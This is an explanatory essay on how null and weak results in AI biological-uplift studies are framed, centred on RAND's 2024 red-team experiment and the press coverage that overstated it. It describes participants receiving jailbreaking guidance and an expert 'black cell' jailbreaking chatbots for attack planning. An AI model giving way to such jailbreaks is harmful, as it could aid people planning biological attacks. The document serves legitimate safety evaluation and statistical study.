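# How Null and Weak Results Are Framed in Studies of AI Biological Uplift

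## What an uplift study measures and how to read a null result

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with only the internet. AI companies and policy researchers run such studies to judge, among other things, whether a chatbot could help someone carry out a biological attack. Two studies of that risk came out within a week of each other in January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the American policy research institute RAND, compared attack plans that small teams drew up with and without a chatbot. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), individuals worked through research tasks.

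Neither RAND nor OpenAI found a statistically significant difference. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted RAND as concluding that the models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by non-state actors. OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift". These statements make the results seem to conflict, but a non-significant difference supports a weaker conclusion than most summaries suggest, so the experiments may not have disagreed.

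### Why the comparison is with the internet

The chatbots in both studies run on large language models, programs trained on huge quantities of text that answer questions in ordinary prose. By 2024, several research groups had shown that people could get such models to give out information relevant to biological threats. OpenAI cited that work when it explained its study design, but noted that the information might already be easy to find online. A model adds little to the danger if it only repeats a public website. So researchers measure uplift against an internet-only group, people who attempt the same task without a model. They assign participants at random so that the groups do not differ systematically in skill or motivation.

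McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) use a similar definition in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, with internet search as their example of a "status quo" tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that "uplift" implies improvement, although a treatment's effect can be positive, zero or negative. A chatbot that gives confident but wrong answers could leave people worse off than a search engine would.

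The difference between the groups can also be small because participants don't follow their assignments, rather than because the model is harmless. Some internet-only participants may secretly use a chatbot, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats as likely in online studies because the tools are freely available. Some participants given the model may ignore it. Both behaviors shrink the measured difference, however much the model can help someone who uses it properly.

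Graders may mark a written plan or a set of answers to research questions, but both are proxies for the real-world harm people fear. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against comparing uplift estimates directly across written tests, computer-only analyses and laboratory work, and asks for separate figures for users with different levels of expertise. A null result therefore applies only to the model, task and kind of participant tested.

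### An invented study

Suppose forty volunteers do a research task, which graders mark from 0 to 10. Twenty have only the internet and average 5.0. The other twenty also have an AI model and average 5.8. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely marks spread around the average, is 2 points in each group.

The **effect size** is the size of the difference. It can be accurately reported as 0.8 points, a score 1.16 times as high, or 0.4 standard deviations, so "sixteen per cent better" and "less than one point out of ten" describe the same finding. Standard deviations let readers compare studies that used different scales.

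The **p-value** is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the model made no difference. Here it is about 0.21. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this is a null result. It is also a weak result, because the estimate points in one direction but is imprecise. The calculation assumes that the model makes no difference, so 0.21 is not the probability that this assumption is true, though people often read it that way.

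That figure comes from a **two-sided** test, which counts a gap in either direction as a surprise. A **one-sided** test counts only a gap in the expected direction, which halves p to about 0.11. The choice of test can determine whether a result is significant. If the gap had been 1.1 points, the same marks would have given a one-sided p of 0.045 (significant) and a two-sided p of 0.09 (not significant).

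The **confidence interval** is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. At the usual 95% level, it runs from about −0.5 to 2.1 points, so the model may have lowered the volunteers' marks slightly or raised them by as much as two points on a ten-point scale. Describing the result only as "not significant" leaves out this range.

The interval is wide because the study is small. **Statistical power** is the chance that a study of a given size finds a significant difference when there is a true effect of a stated size. If the model does add 0.8 points, a study with twenty people in each group has about a 23% chance of detecting it with the two-sided test. The researchers would report a null result about three times out of four, even though the model helps. They would need roughly a hundred people in each group to raise the chance of detection to 80%.

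Testing many things at once raises the chance of a false alarm. If volunteers do five separate tasks and the model helps with none of them, a threshold of 0.05 for each task gives about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. The **Bonferroni correction** divides the threshold by the number of tests, so the threshold for each task becomes 0.01. This also reduces power. For any one task with a true effect of 0.8 points, the chance of detection falls from 23% to about 9%.

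*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims that AI has an effect, on the ground that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. That is sensible for a claim that a chatbot makes programmers faster. In the invented study, though, it would leave about a 5% chance of detecting the 0.8-point effect, and for someone watching for a hazard, missing a real effect is usually the worse mistake. The guidelines also call for larger samples, and for effect sizes and intervals beside every p-value, but neither safeguard protects a reader who is told only whether the result was significant.

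### Three different claims

People tend to report a result like the hypothetical study's as "no significant difference", "no difference", or "no meaningful difference". These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

"No significant difference" means that the test on this sample gave a p-value above the chosen threshold. The study fully supports that claim, and Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, calls this wording the only safe way to report a high p-value.

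The study does not support "no difference" as a claim about the model. The observed gap of 0.8 is halfway between zero and 1.6, so the data fit a true gain of 1.6 points as well as they fit no gain. Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio. Halsey reports a proposal to treat a ratio of 8 in favour of "no effect" as moderately strong evidence. In the invented study, the ratio is 1 when the alternative is a gain of 1.6 points. A bigger sample could not establish that there is literally no difference either. The psychologist Daniël Lakens explains in his textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* that no experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, because results always vary a little around the true value.

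Researchers can test the claim that policymakers usually want, "no meaningful difference," but they first have to define how large a difference would be meaningful. The statisticians Hodges and Lehmann suggested in 1954 testing whether two averages differ by less than the smallest difference of practical interest. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) sets out the usual modern procedure. The researcher fixes an upper and a lower bound before seeing the data, such as one point either way. One test then checks whether the observed difference is significantly below the upper bound, and a second checks whether it is significantly above the lower one. If both succeed, the researcher can reject every effect large enough to matter. Checking whether a 90% confidence interval fits entirely between the bounds gives the same answer (90% because each test runs at 5%). When the only worry is that a model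 helps too much, only the upper bound matters.

The invented study fails the equivalence test because its 90% interval, about −0.3 to 1.9 points, includes the one-point gain that would matter. The interval also includes zero, and Lakens calls such a result undetermined. A second invented study might have seventy people in each group, the same spread of marks and a gap of 0.2 points. Its 90% interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.8, which excludes a one-point gain. Both studies would appear in a review as "no significant uplift", but only the second gives grounds for reassurance.

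Lakens gives a real example of a reassuring null result. An earlier experiment had found that people made harsher moral judgements after looking at organic food. In a replication with 184 participants, the two groups averaged 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. The replicators had set their bound at 0.384 points, and the equivalence test rejected any larger effect (p = 0.004), so they could say more than that they had failed to find one.

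Ruling out small effects is expensive because it takes many participants. If the smallest effect that matters is half a standard deviation, as one point is in the invented study, then by Lakens's figures a study needs 70 people per group to have an 80% chance of excluding it, assuming the true effect is zero. The number rises to 429 for a fifth of a standard deviation and 1,713 for a tenth. If even slight help with a catastrophic act would matter, excluding it would take an experiment that nobody is likely to fund.

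The bound also needs a justification. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis use the smallest effect their resources allow them to detect. That is a reasonable way to start a field, but a research budget doesn't show how much help would be dangerous, so for biological uplift the bound has to come from people who understand attacks. OpenAI conceded in January 2024 that it was not yet clear what level of extra access to information would be dangerous. Without a bound, a study cannot support the third claim, and a researcher who sets one after seeing the results can choose whatever bound suits them.

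### Absence of evidence

Medical statisticians had been complaining about this for decades before 2024. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a note in the *BMJ*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference, because the word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference.

Their main example was a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins. The trial's researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100. If the difference they were looking for was real, they had a 5% chance of a significant result, about the same as the chance of a false positive if there was no difference. They still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

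In a second, more serious example, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant benefit. When researchers pooled all 24, they found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland blamed the run of non-significant results for a long delay before doctors recognized the treatment's value.

Then they turned to hazards, the part of the note that bears most directly on AI. A doctor who declines a new drug for lack of evidence is usually being prudent, but an official who declines to act on a suspected danger for the same reason may not be. Their examples included pesticide residues in drinking water and the possible spread of mad cow disease from cattle to people, which was still an open question in 1995. When someone claims there is no evidence that A causes B, they advised first checking whether any data exist and, if so, looking at the size of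 the association and its confidence interval. How hard to look should depend on how serious the suspected effect is and how many people it could reach.

The warning against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect has not worked very well. Lakens searched one psychology journal and found 108 articles that used the words "no effect", nearly all of them based on a non-significant test. Halsey estimates that around half of scientific papers make this mistake.

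### What happens in the retelling

The errors described so far are ones researchers make about their own numbers. Medicine also has good evidence on how findings change as people summarise them.

Boutron and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, collected 616 reports of randomised trials from December 2006 and kept the 72 with a clear main outcome and no significant difference on it. Two readers checked each report for "spin", which the study defined as any way of writing, whatever the motive, that plays up the treatment's benefit or draws attention away from the null result. They found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts (95% confidence interval 46% to 70%) and in 18% of the titles. In 24% of the reports, the abstract's conclusion covered only how well the treatment worked.

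Later reviews in single specialties found similar or higher rates of spin. In cardiology, *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covered 93 trials with non-significant main outcomes and found spin in 57% of the abstracts. In children's dentistry, *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found it in 40 of 51 abstracts. Spin also seems to influence experts. Boutron's group randomly gave 300 clinicians an abstract either with or without spin, and those who read the spun version rated the treatment as more beneficial, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*.

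These percentages do not carry over to AI studies. A researcher who tests a drug generally hopes it works, so spin in medicine tends to favour finding an effect. The likely direction of spin in an uplift study is much less obvious, and a company that tests its own product has reasons to lean both ways. Still, the reviewers of the dentistry abstracts counted one as spin because it described groups with no significant difference as "comparable". Researchers in any field can make the same mistake of treating "no significant difference" as "no difference".

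*The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared all 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and 668 related news stories, with the original papers. It counted a release or story as exaggerated if it gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, made a stronger causal claim from a correlation, or presented a finding in animals as one about people. Between 33% and 40% of the releases were exaggerated, depending on the type of exaggeration.

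News stories mostly matched the press release. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the analysis with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015 and found the same pattern for two of the three types.

| Share of news stories that exaggerated | Release exaggerated, 2011 | Release did not, 2011 | Release exaggerated, 2014–15 | Release did not, 2014–15 |
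|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

Bratton and colleagues suspected that their definition of exaggeration caused the failure for advice, because it would count a press officer as exaggerating for adding a sensible caution against eating too much chocolate. They also describe an independent Dutch replication, with 129 press releases and 185 news stories, that found the same link between releases and news.

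Neither British study found a clear gain in coverage from exaggeration, but in the Dutch sample exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. The British result is also a null result and should be read the same way as the others. For causal claims in 2011, the interval for the gain in coverage ran from −9 to 22 percentage points. Sumner and colleagues correctly wrote that any real effect was unlikely to exceed the top of the interval, without claiming that there was no effect.

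These findings are correlational, as both British teams say, and perhaps some papers invite exaggeration from both press officers and journalists. But an earlier study by Yavchitz and colleagues, which Sumner's team cites, examined 41 news stories about randomised trials and found only four that contained spin when the paper's abstract did not. Journalists seem to add less spin than their reputation suggests. The first places to look for a change of meaning are the abstract and the press release, which the researchers wrote or approved.

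The result of an uplift study passes from the data to the paper, the paper's summary, the press release, the headline and finally the title of a forum post. At any of these steps, someone chooses which part of the result to put first and how much certainty to express. Suppose an invented study of forty volunteers finds a gain of 0.8 points, or 16%, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.1. The paper reports no statistically significant difference and gives the interval in a table. Its summary keeps "no significant difference" but leaves out the interval. The press release drops "significant" because it sounds like jargon. The headline becomes "Chatbots no help, study finds", and the forum title is even shorter. Nobody has made anything up, but equally careful writers could start from the same data, lead with the 16% improvement and end with "Chatbots boost scores".

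The steps between a study and its readers vary. OpenAI published its study as a page on its website, so the paper, summary and announcement were one document. RAND published a separate report and press release, and its result reached readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people follow AI risk, under a title that began *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*.

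## The RAND study of January 2024

RAND's experiment compared written attack plans and involved no laboratory work. Mouton and colleagues had 45 researchers play the attackers, 27 of them from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that also helped design the study.

### Teams and scoring

The researchers worked in "cells" of three. Each cell received one of four scenarios, which set out the aims and resources of an imagined attacker: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, or a private military company. The main comparison used twelve "red" cells, three per scenario. One of the three had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot (model A), and one had the internet and a different chatbot (model B). Both chatbots date from summer 2023. RAND did not name them because it was studying language models in general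 and did not want single examples to mislead readers about any one product.

RAND suggested that each red cell include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models well. The cells had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. They could read only English-language sources and could not use print or the dark web. Every cell also received a two-page guide to AI assistants that included some advice on "jailbreaking", which means wording requests to get past a model's refusals.

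Eight experts then scored the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Two of the eight worked at RAND and two at Gryphon. They followed a Delphi procedure, a structured way of pooling expert judgement. Each expert first scored the plans alone, then all eight met for two days. For each plan, the expert with the lowest score explained it, the expert with the highest score replied, and the others added anything those two had missed. Everyone then submitted a final score.

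The viability score is the geometric mean of the biological and operational feasibility scores, or the square root of their product. It gives uneven plans a lower score than an ordinary average would. A plan with 3 for both biology and operations scores 3.0, while a plan with 5 and 1 scores only 2.2, although the ordinary average is 3 in both cases. RAND reasoned that an attack needs both parts to work. The choice matters little, since ordinary averages of RAND's published scores give the same overall difference between the groups.

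Each cell produced one plan, so the 45 participants yielded only 15 data points, and the main comparison uses 12. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, lists RAND's sample as 15 cells but gives a p-value that comes from only 12. Amazon's study had 527 red teams across four kinds of weapon. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews with researchers about 16 uplift studies, reports a median sample of 110 participants. Ella Guest, a co-author of that paper, also worked on the RAND study.

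### The scores

RAND published the viability score of every red cell:

| Scenario | Internet only | Model A | Model B | Average of A and B | Difference from internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 | 2.43 | −0.78 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 | 4.18 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 | 2.81 | −0.76 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 | 3.80 | +0.81 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | 3.30 | −0.22 |

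The plans from the eight cells with a chatbot scored slightly worse on average than those from the four without (3.30 against 3.52, p = 0.64). *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, counts RAND's study among those that found a "non-significant increase in risk", but RAND's estimate was a decrease.

The model A cells scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only cells (p = 0.87), and the model B cells scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). Model A's cells scored higher than the internet-only cells in two scenarios and lower in two, while model B's cells scored higher only in scenario 4. The internet-only cell in that scenario may have been unusually weak, because it spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise. Without scenario 4, the average difference would have been −0.57 instead of −0.22.

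The overall score also combines two parts that moved in opposite directions. Cells with a chatbot scored 0.75 points lower on biological feasibility (p = 0.37) and 0.31 points higher on operational feasibility (p = 0.41). The largest gain was for model A on operations, at 0.88 points (p = 0.14). Mouton and colleagues reasonably thought this gain might be due to chance, since cells with a chatbot outscored internet-only cells in just one of four comparisons. Yet they discussed several possible causes for model B's lower viability, even though the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = 0.25) and chance could also explain it. They did warn that the data could not show which cause was correct.

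All the plans fell in RAND's "untenable" or "problematic" bands. The best red cell scored 5.11, and the "satisfactory" band begins at 7.

### The effects that the scores allow

RAND reported t-values and p-values but no confidence intervals. The intervals and power figures below were calculated for this report from the twelve scores in the table. They assume that scores roughly follow a bell curve, which twelve plans are too few to check.

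A t-value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, the typical amount by which chance would shift that difference. RAND reported t = −0.49, with an endnote that defines the t-value but doesn't specify which version of the test was used or whether it was one-sided or two-sided. The published scores indicate a two-sided Welch's test, which gives t = −0.49 and p = 0.64, matching RAND's figures. The textbook version, which assumes that both groups vary equally, gives t = −0.41 and p = 0.69. That assumption looks doubtful here, because the standard deviation was 0.99 points among the cells with a chatbot and 0.58 among those without.

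Welch's test gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1.25 to +0.80 points. The chatbots may have lowered the average plan's score by more than a point or raised it from 3.5 to 4.3. On RAND's scale, 3 means "significant flaws, requiring substantial revisions" and 4 means "multiple flaws, necessitating additional effort", so a gain of 0.8 would be a modest but real improvement.

The scenarios differed in difficulty, and the scorers considered the biology easiest in scenario 2. One could therefore compare cells within each scenario instead and average the four differences in the last column of the table. This removes some of the noise, but with only four differences to estimate from, the interval widens to about −1.4 to +1.0.

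The intervals for the separate models are wider still, at about −1.8 to +2.0 points for model A and about −1.6 to +0.5 for model B. The interval for the operational gain with model A is about −0.5 to +2.3. The experiment was unlikely to detect any appreciable difference in usefulness between the two chatbots.

A chatbot would have had to add about 3.5 points to bring the average internet-only plan up to "satisfactory", and all the viability intervals exclude a gain that large. RAND could fairly say that neither model, as its teams used it, came close to turning a typical poor plan into a workable one. The data don't settle whether either model helped by a smaller amount.

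### RAND's own statement about power

Mouton and colleagues wrote in their conclusions that their sample "could have statistically detected" a change of about 1.0 point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large.

With Welch's test, an observed difference of 1.0 point would just have reached significance. If a chatbot's true effect were 1.0 point, the observed difference would fall below that threshold by chance about half the time, and RAND would have reported a null result. For the study to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect, the true effect would have to be about 1.4 points, which is 40% of the internet-only average.

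The "tenfold" figure is harder to reproduce. The sample needed grows with the square of the precision required, and 1.0 is about 4.5 times 0.22, which suggests roughly a twentyfold increase. Larger samples also have a slightly lower bar for significance, and allowing for that brings the figure down to about sixteen. Two other tests come nearer to ten, but neither matches RAND's first figure as well:

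| Test | Difference that just reaches significance with 12 cells | Increase in sample for a difference of 0.22 to reach significance |
|---|---|---|
| Welch, two-sided | 1.0 points | about 16 times |
| Welch, one-sided | 0.8 points | about 11.5 times |
| Paired by scenario, two-sided | 1.2 points | about 11.5 times |

RAND may have used different tests for the two figures or rounded generously. Either way, the sample was too small to give a reliable answer. With ten times as many cells, a two-sided Welch test would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true difference of 0.22. An 80% chance would require about 33 times the original number, or roughly 400 cells and 1,200 researchers.

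Walsh correctly observed that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants. In RAND's case, however, the significant result would have been that chatbots made plans worse. The more useful benefit of a bigger study would have been a narrower interval, which would have shown whether gains of half a point or more were still possible.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting an uplift experiment state clearly what it does and does not have the power to show. RAND partly did this in 2024, before that standard existed, but gave the figures only in the conclusions. The key findings on the first page include a general wish for more sensitive tests in future but don't indicate how large an effect this one could have missed.

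### The crimson and black cells

RAND ran three extra cells, all in scenario 3 and all with a chatbot. Two of them, the "crimson" cells, had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. They come closest to the novices who figure in many worries about AI and biological weapons. The one with model A scored 2.12, the third-lowest of all 15 plans, and the one with model B scored 1.25, the lowest.

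Those scores suggest that a chatbot did not make up for missing expertise, but they cannot show whether it helped, because no crimson cell worked with the internet alone. A similar team without a model might have scored 1.0 or 2.5. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged the missing comparison and said that novices were not their main focus.

The "black" cell was formed because the red cells were struggling to get useful answers from the models. Its members were highly experienced with language models and skilled at jailbreaking, but had no background in biology or operations. They used model B and produced the highest-scoring plan of the exercise, at 5.24. In the same scenario, the internet-only red cell scored 3.57 and the red cell with model B scored 3.24.

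After reading the chat logs and talking to the black cell, Mouton and colleagues concluded that the biological part of its plan came mainly from diligent reading of the academic literature, and that the team had not relied on the model for its central tactics. The plan's score is not fully comparable with the others. The black cell started and finished late, only four experts marked its plan, and the plan did not go through the two-day discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by an average of more than half a point. A deduction of that size would put the black cell at about 4.7, still ahead of every plan except one.

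RAND was probably right to leave this cell out of the main comparison, which it designed around teams with a different mix of skills. Still, one plan can change the result considerably. Adding the black cell to the eight red cells that had a chatbot raises their average from 3.30 to 3.52 and eliminates the difference from the internet-only cells. Adding the two crimson cells as well lowers the average to 3.18.

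Mouton and colleagues took the extra cells as a sign that a team's make-up mattered more than access to a model, and Walsh drew the same conclusion. The scores fit this interpretation, although three cells with no internet-only counterparts cannot measure either influence very well. The large variation between teams for reasons unrelated to the chatbot also helps explain why the study had so little power, because it makes a small effect of the chatbot hard to detect.

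### Chat logs, debriefs and refusals

RAND based its conclusion on the chat logs and interviews with the cells as well as the scores. The researchers read all the logs. Some would give the logs and interviews more weight than the significance test. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should describe how AI changes what people do. Researchers can see from a log that a model gave someone a crucial piece of information even when there are far too few teams for a statistical test.

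Mouton and colleagues searched the logs for "harmful" outputs, which they defined as ones that could substantially increase the risk a malicious actor poses, and found none. They found some "unfortunate" outputs, meaning problematic or inappropriate ones, and described four of the worse examples. They judged that these generally repeated what was already available online. They also saw no output with critical information that gave the cells with a chatbot a meaningful benefit over the others.

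This is useful evidence that does not depend on the number of cells, but it answers a rather narrow question. RAND defined a meaningful advantage as useful information that an attacker could not readily get elsewhere. That definition excludes help a chatbot might give by finding public information faster or explaining it better. One model A cell said that its model "just saves time". If saving time lets a team write a better plan within 80 hours, the scores should reflect it, but they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

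In the debriefs, users' comments on model A were mostly negative. They complained that it refused to answer or gave little detail, and several went back to ordinary searching. Comments on model B were more positive. Three of its four red cells found it fairly forthcoming, though they mentioned making repeated attempts and needing to check facts. The fourth thought the model might have slowed them down.

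These opinions were a poor guide to the scores. The three cells that spoke well of model B each scored below the internet-only cell in their scenario, while the dissatisfied fourth cell scored above its own. The model A cell in scenario 4 found its model very hard to jailbreak, yet scored 1.23 points above its internet-only counterpart, the largest gain in the table. Eight cells are too few to establish a pattern, but people's impressions of whether a chatbot helped them, favourable or unfavourable, evidently cannot replace a measurement.

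Mouton and colleagues thought that model A's refusals, which drove its users back to the internet, probably explained why those cells scored about the same as the internet-only cells. If so, the null result for model A partly reflects its safeguards, and refusals are weak evidence about what the model could contribute without them. RAND acknowledged that it did not test any models without guardrails or any trained further for the purpose. It added that such models might be less capable at the time but could become more capable and less restricted.

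Refusals are unlikely to have hidden a very large benefit, though. Model B discussed attacks more readily than model A, yet the red cells using it did worse on average. The black cell knew how to get past refusals and still got most of what it needed from published papers. The evidence on safeguards is therefore mixed, and it comes from only two models, which outsiders cannot identify and retest.

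### "Beyond the capability frontier"

RAND's first key finding is that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond" the capability frontier of large language models (LLMs) as assistive tools. In the next sentence, RAND reports that the difference in viability between plans made with and without LLMs was not statistically significant. Mouton and colleagues repeated the claim in their conclusions, writing that they had not measured how far beyond the frontier the task lies, "only that it does".

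The word "frontier" comes from a study of management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. As RAND summarised it, consultants who used a language model improved the quality of their work by more than 40% on tasks inside the frontier, but were 19% less likely to reach the right answer on a task outside it. In that sense, a task lies beyond the frontier if the model doesn't help people do it better. To show that attack planning lies beyond the frontier, RAND would have needed to rule out any gain large enough to matter. It never said how large that would be, and its scores are compatible with a gain of 0.8 points.

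The claim is easier to defend if "beyond the frontier" means that a chatbot could not raise a typical plan to a satisfactory standard, which the scores support for both models. But the phrase "as assistive tools" suggests the broader meaning, that the models were no real help, and RAND's evidence for that was mainly its reading of the logs.

Elsewhere the report is much more careful. It says that the lack of significance might be due to the small sample, and lists three other possible reasons: the researchers may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, the study's design may have prevented realistic planning, and biological attacks may simply be very hard to plan well. It acknowledges that either of the first two of these could produce a null result even if language models did pose a threat. The final paragraph says that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence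 of risk", and that within the limits of its method the study did not identify any substantial advantage from a language model.

It is difficult to hold both positions. If a weak design could have produced the null result regardless of what the models can do, the result cannot establish that the task is beyond them. The final paragraph is the better summary of the experiment, because it describes what the researchers looked for and did not find. The key finding, which readers see on the first page, presents the null result as a fact about the models. The abstract's wording falls between the two. Mouton and colleagues say there that the models "did not measurably change the operational risk" of an attack, which is accurate as long as the reader notices "measurably" and knows how coarse the measurement was.

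"Operational risk" is a broader term than what the study measured, which was the quality of written plans. Walsh thought RAND's conclusion might be overstated for this reason. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) places the study among those that test planning and information retrieval on paper, not hands-on laboratory skill. RAND had made the same distinction, and noted that carrying out a plan would probably be harder than writing one.

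Mouton and colleagues did not know whether attack planning was just beyond the abilities of the 2023 models or far beyond them, so they left open how long their finding would last. But by 2025 other RAND researchers had concluded, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), that newer models could already guide a motivated user towards developing a biological weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with 2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those tasks were quite unlike RAND's, so the result does not show that the 2024 study was wrong about the models it tested.

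## How the RAND result was reported

RAND published a preliminary report on this project in October 2023 and the final report in January 2024. Headlines about both reports went further than the evidence. Those about the preliminary report warned that chatbots could help people plan biological attacks, although RAND had not yet published a comparison with an internet-only group. Those about the final report said that chatbots did not add to the risk, but RAND's comparison included only twelve cells.

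### The preliminary report of October 2023

The preliminary report gave examples of what the chatbots had written. RAND's *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), a newsletter item, described two of the exchanges. It concluded that language models "can produce concerning outputs that could assist in planning a biological attack" and that it "remains to be seen" whether this is a new level of threat, beyond the harmful information already online.

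The Guardian's headline, that chatbots "could help plan bioweapon attacks", closely follows RAND's first sentence, so it is hard to call it an exaggeration. But it omits the second sentence, and with it the question of uplift. "Could help" may mean only that a chatbot's answer contains something relevant to an attack, which anyone can check by reading the answer. It may also mean that a person with the chatbot would do better than a person with a search engine, and RAND had not yet published any evidence on that. Most readers probably took the headline in the stronger sense, since there is little point in warning people about a chatbot that is no more useful than a search engine.

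Some outlets went further. A trade-press article, *AI ramps up threat of low cost biological weapons*, called the results "chilling enough", and its title presents the threat as already higher, a question RAND had left open. Fast Company Middle East wrote that the models could fill gaps in attackers' knowledge and that this "could be all the help they need". Both articles also reported that the models were not giving explicit instructions for making a weapon.

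The RAND report also had sceptics. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought it oversimplified what it takes to make a biological weapon, according to the AI news site DailyAI. He conceded that a chatbot might save some time over a search engine, but asked whether the user would know how to do the hard laboratory work. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that the study was still in progress and had no results yet.

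The final report includes both exchanges from the October newsletter among the four "unfortunate" outputs that Mouton and colleagues judged no more harmful than material already online. The exchanges had supported a warning in October and a reassurance in January, after RAND had looked at what people could find and do without a chatbot.

### From the report to the newsletter

RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), the 25 January newsletter item announcing the final report, made a stronger claim than the report did. The headline of DailyAI's *RAND report says LLMs don’t increase risk of biological attacks* (2024) then omitted when the claim applied.

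| Where | Wording | What the claim is about |
|---|---|---|
| Report, key findings | "no statistically significant difference" | Plans written with and without a language model |
| Web summary | "did not measurably change the risk" | Attacks, and the existing generation of language models |
| Press release title | "Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk" | Attacks, and current artificial intelligence |
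| Newsletter | "not capable of helping" | What existing language models can do |
| DailyAI headline | "don't increase risk" | Attacks, and language models of any date |

The first change appears in the summary that RAND supplied for library and web listings, which refers to attacks instead of plans. A finding about plans may not hold for attacks, because a better plan is of little use to someone who cannot do the laboratory work, and a chatbot that adds nothing to a written plan might still help in the laboratory. The summary keeps the word "measurably" but refers to a whole generation of models, although RAND tested two.

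The press release was titled "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack". "Meaningfully" is a judgement about how large an increase would matter, unlike "measurably", which describes what a study could detect. RAND never set a threshold for a meaningful increase, so its experiment could not test whether the increase fell below it. "Artificial intelligence" is also much broader than "language models", since it includes the specialised tools that biologists use to design molecules, which the experiment did not include. DailyAI gave the press release's title as the title of the report.

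The title of RAND's press release combines wording from two sentences by Mouton and colleagues. In their findings, they wrote that the models they studied did "not appear to significantly increase the risks of a biological weapon attack". In their last paragraph, they used "meaningfully" when discussing the viability of attack planning. The release's title joins "meaningfully" to "attack" and leaves out "appear" and "that we studied".

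The sentence Walsh quoted in the *Bulletin*, that language models "do not increase the risk", is even stronger because it omits the word "meaningfully". That sentence does not appear in the body of the report and probably comes from the release.

The newsletter made the strongest claim, that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". A null result cannot support this claim. A single team that got real help would refute it, and the lack of a clear average advantage across eight teams does not rule that out, especially when one of them had said that its model saved time. The word "facilitate" also extends the claim beyond planning.

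In the newsletter, RAND stated the claim about capability as fact, introducing it with "The results show", but hedged the claim about risk with "This suggests". The claim about capability was the uncertain step, because if the models really were incapable of helping, it would follow almost automatically that they added no risk.

DailyAI left "current" and "meaningfully" out of its headline but included both in the article's first sentence. It paraphrased the result as meaning that ChatGPT would not tell anyone anything they couldn't already Google, although it had noted a few lines earlier that RAND did not name the models. It also said that RAND had "confirmed LeCun's assessment". RAND's result was compatible with LeCun's remarks about search engines, but his main objection concerned laboratory work, which RAND did not test.

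### Which caveats survived

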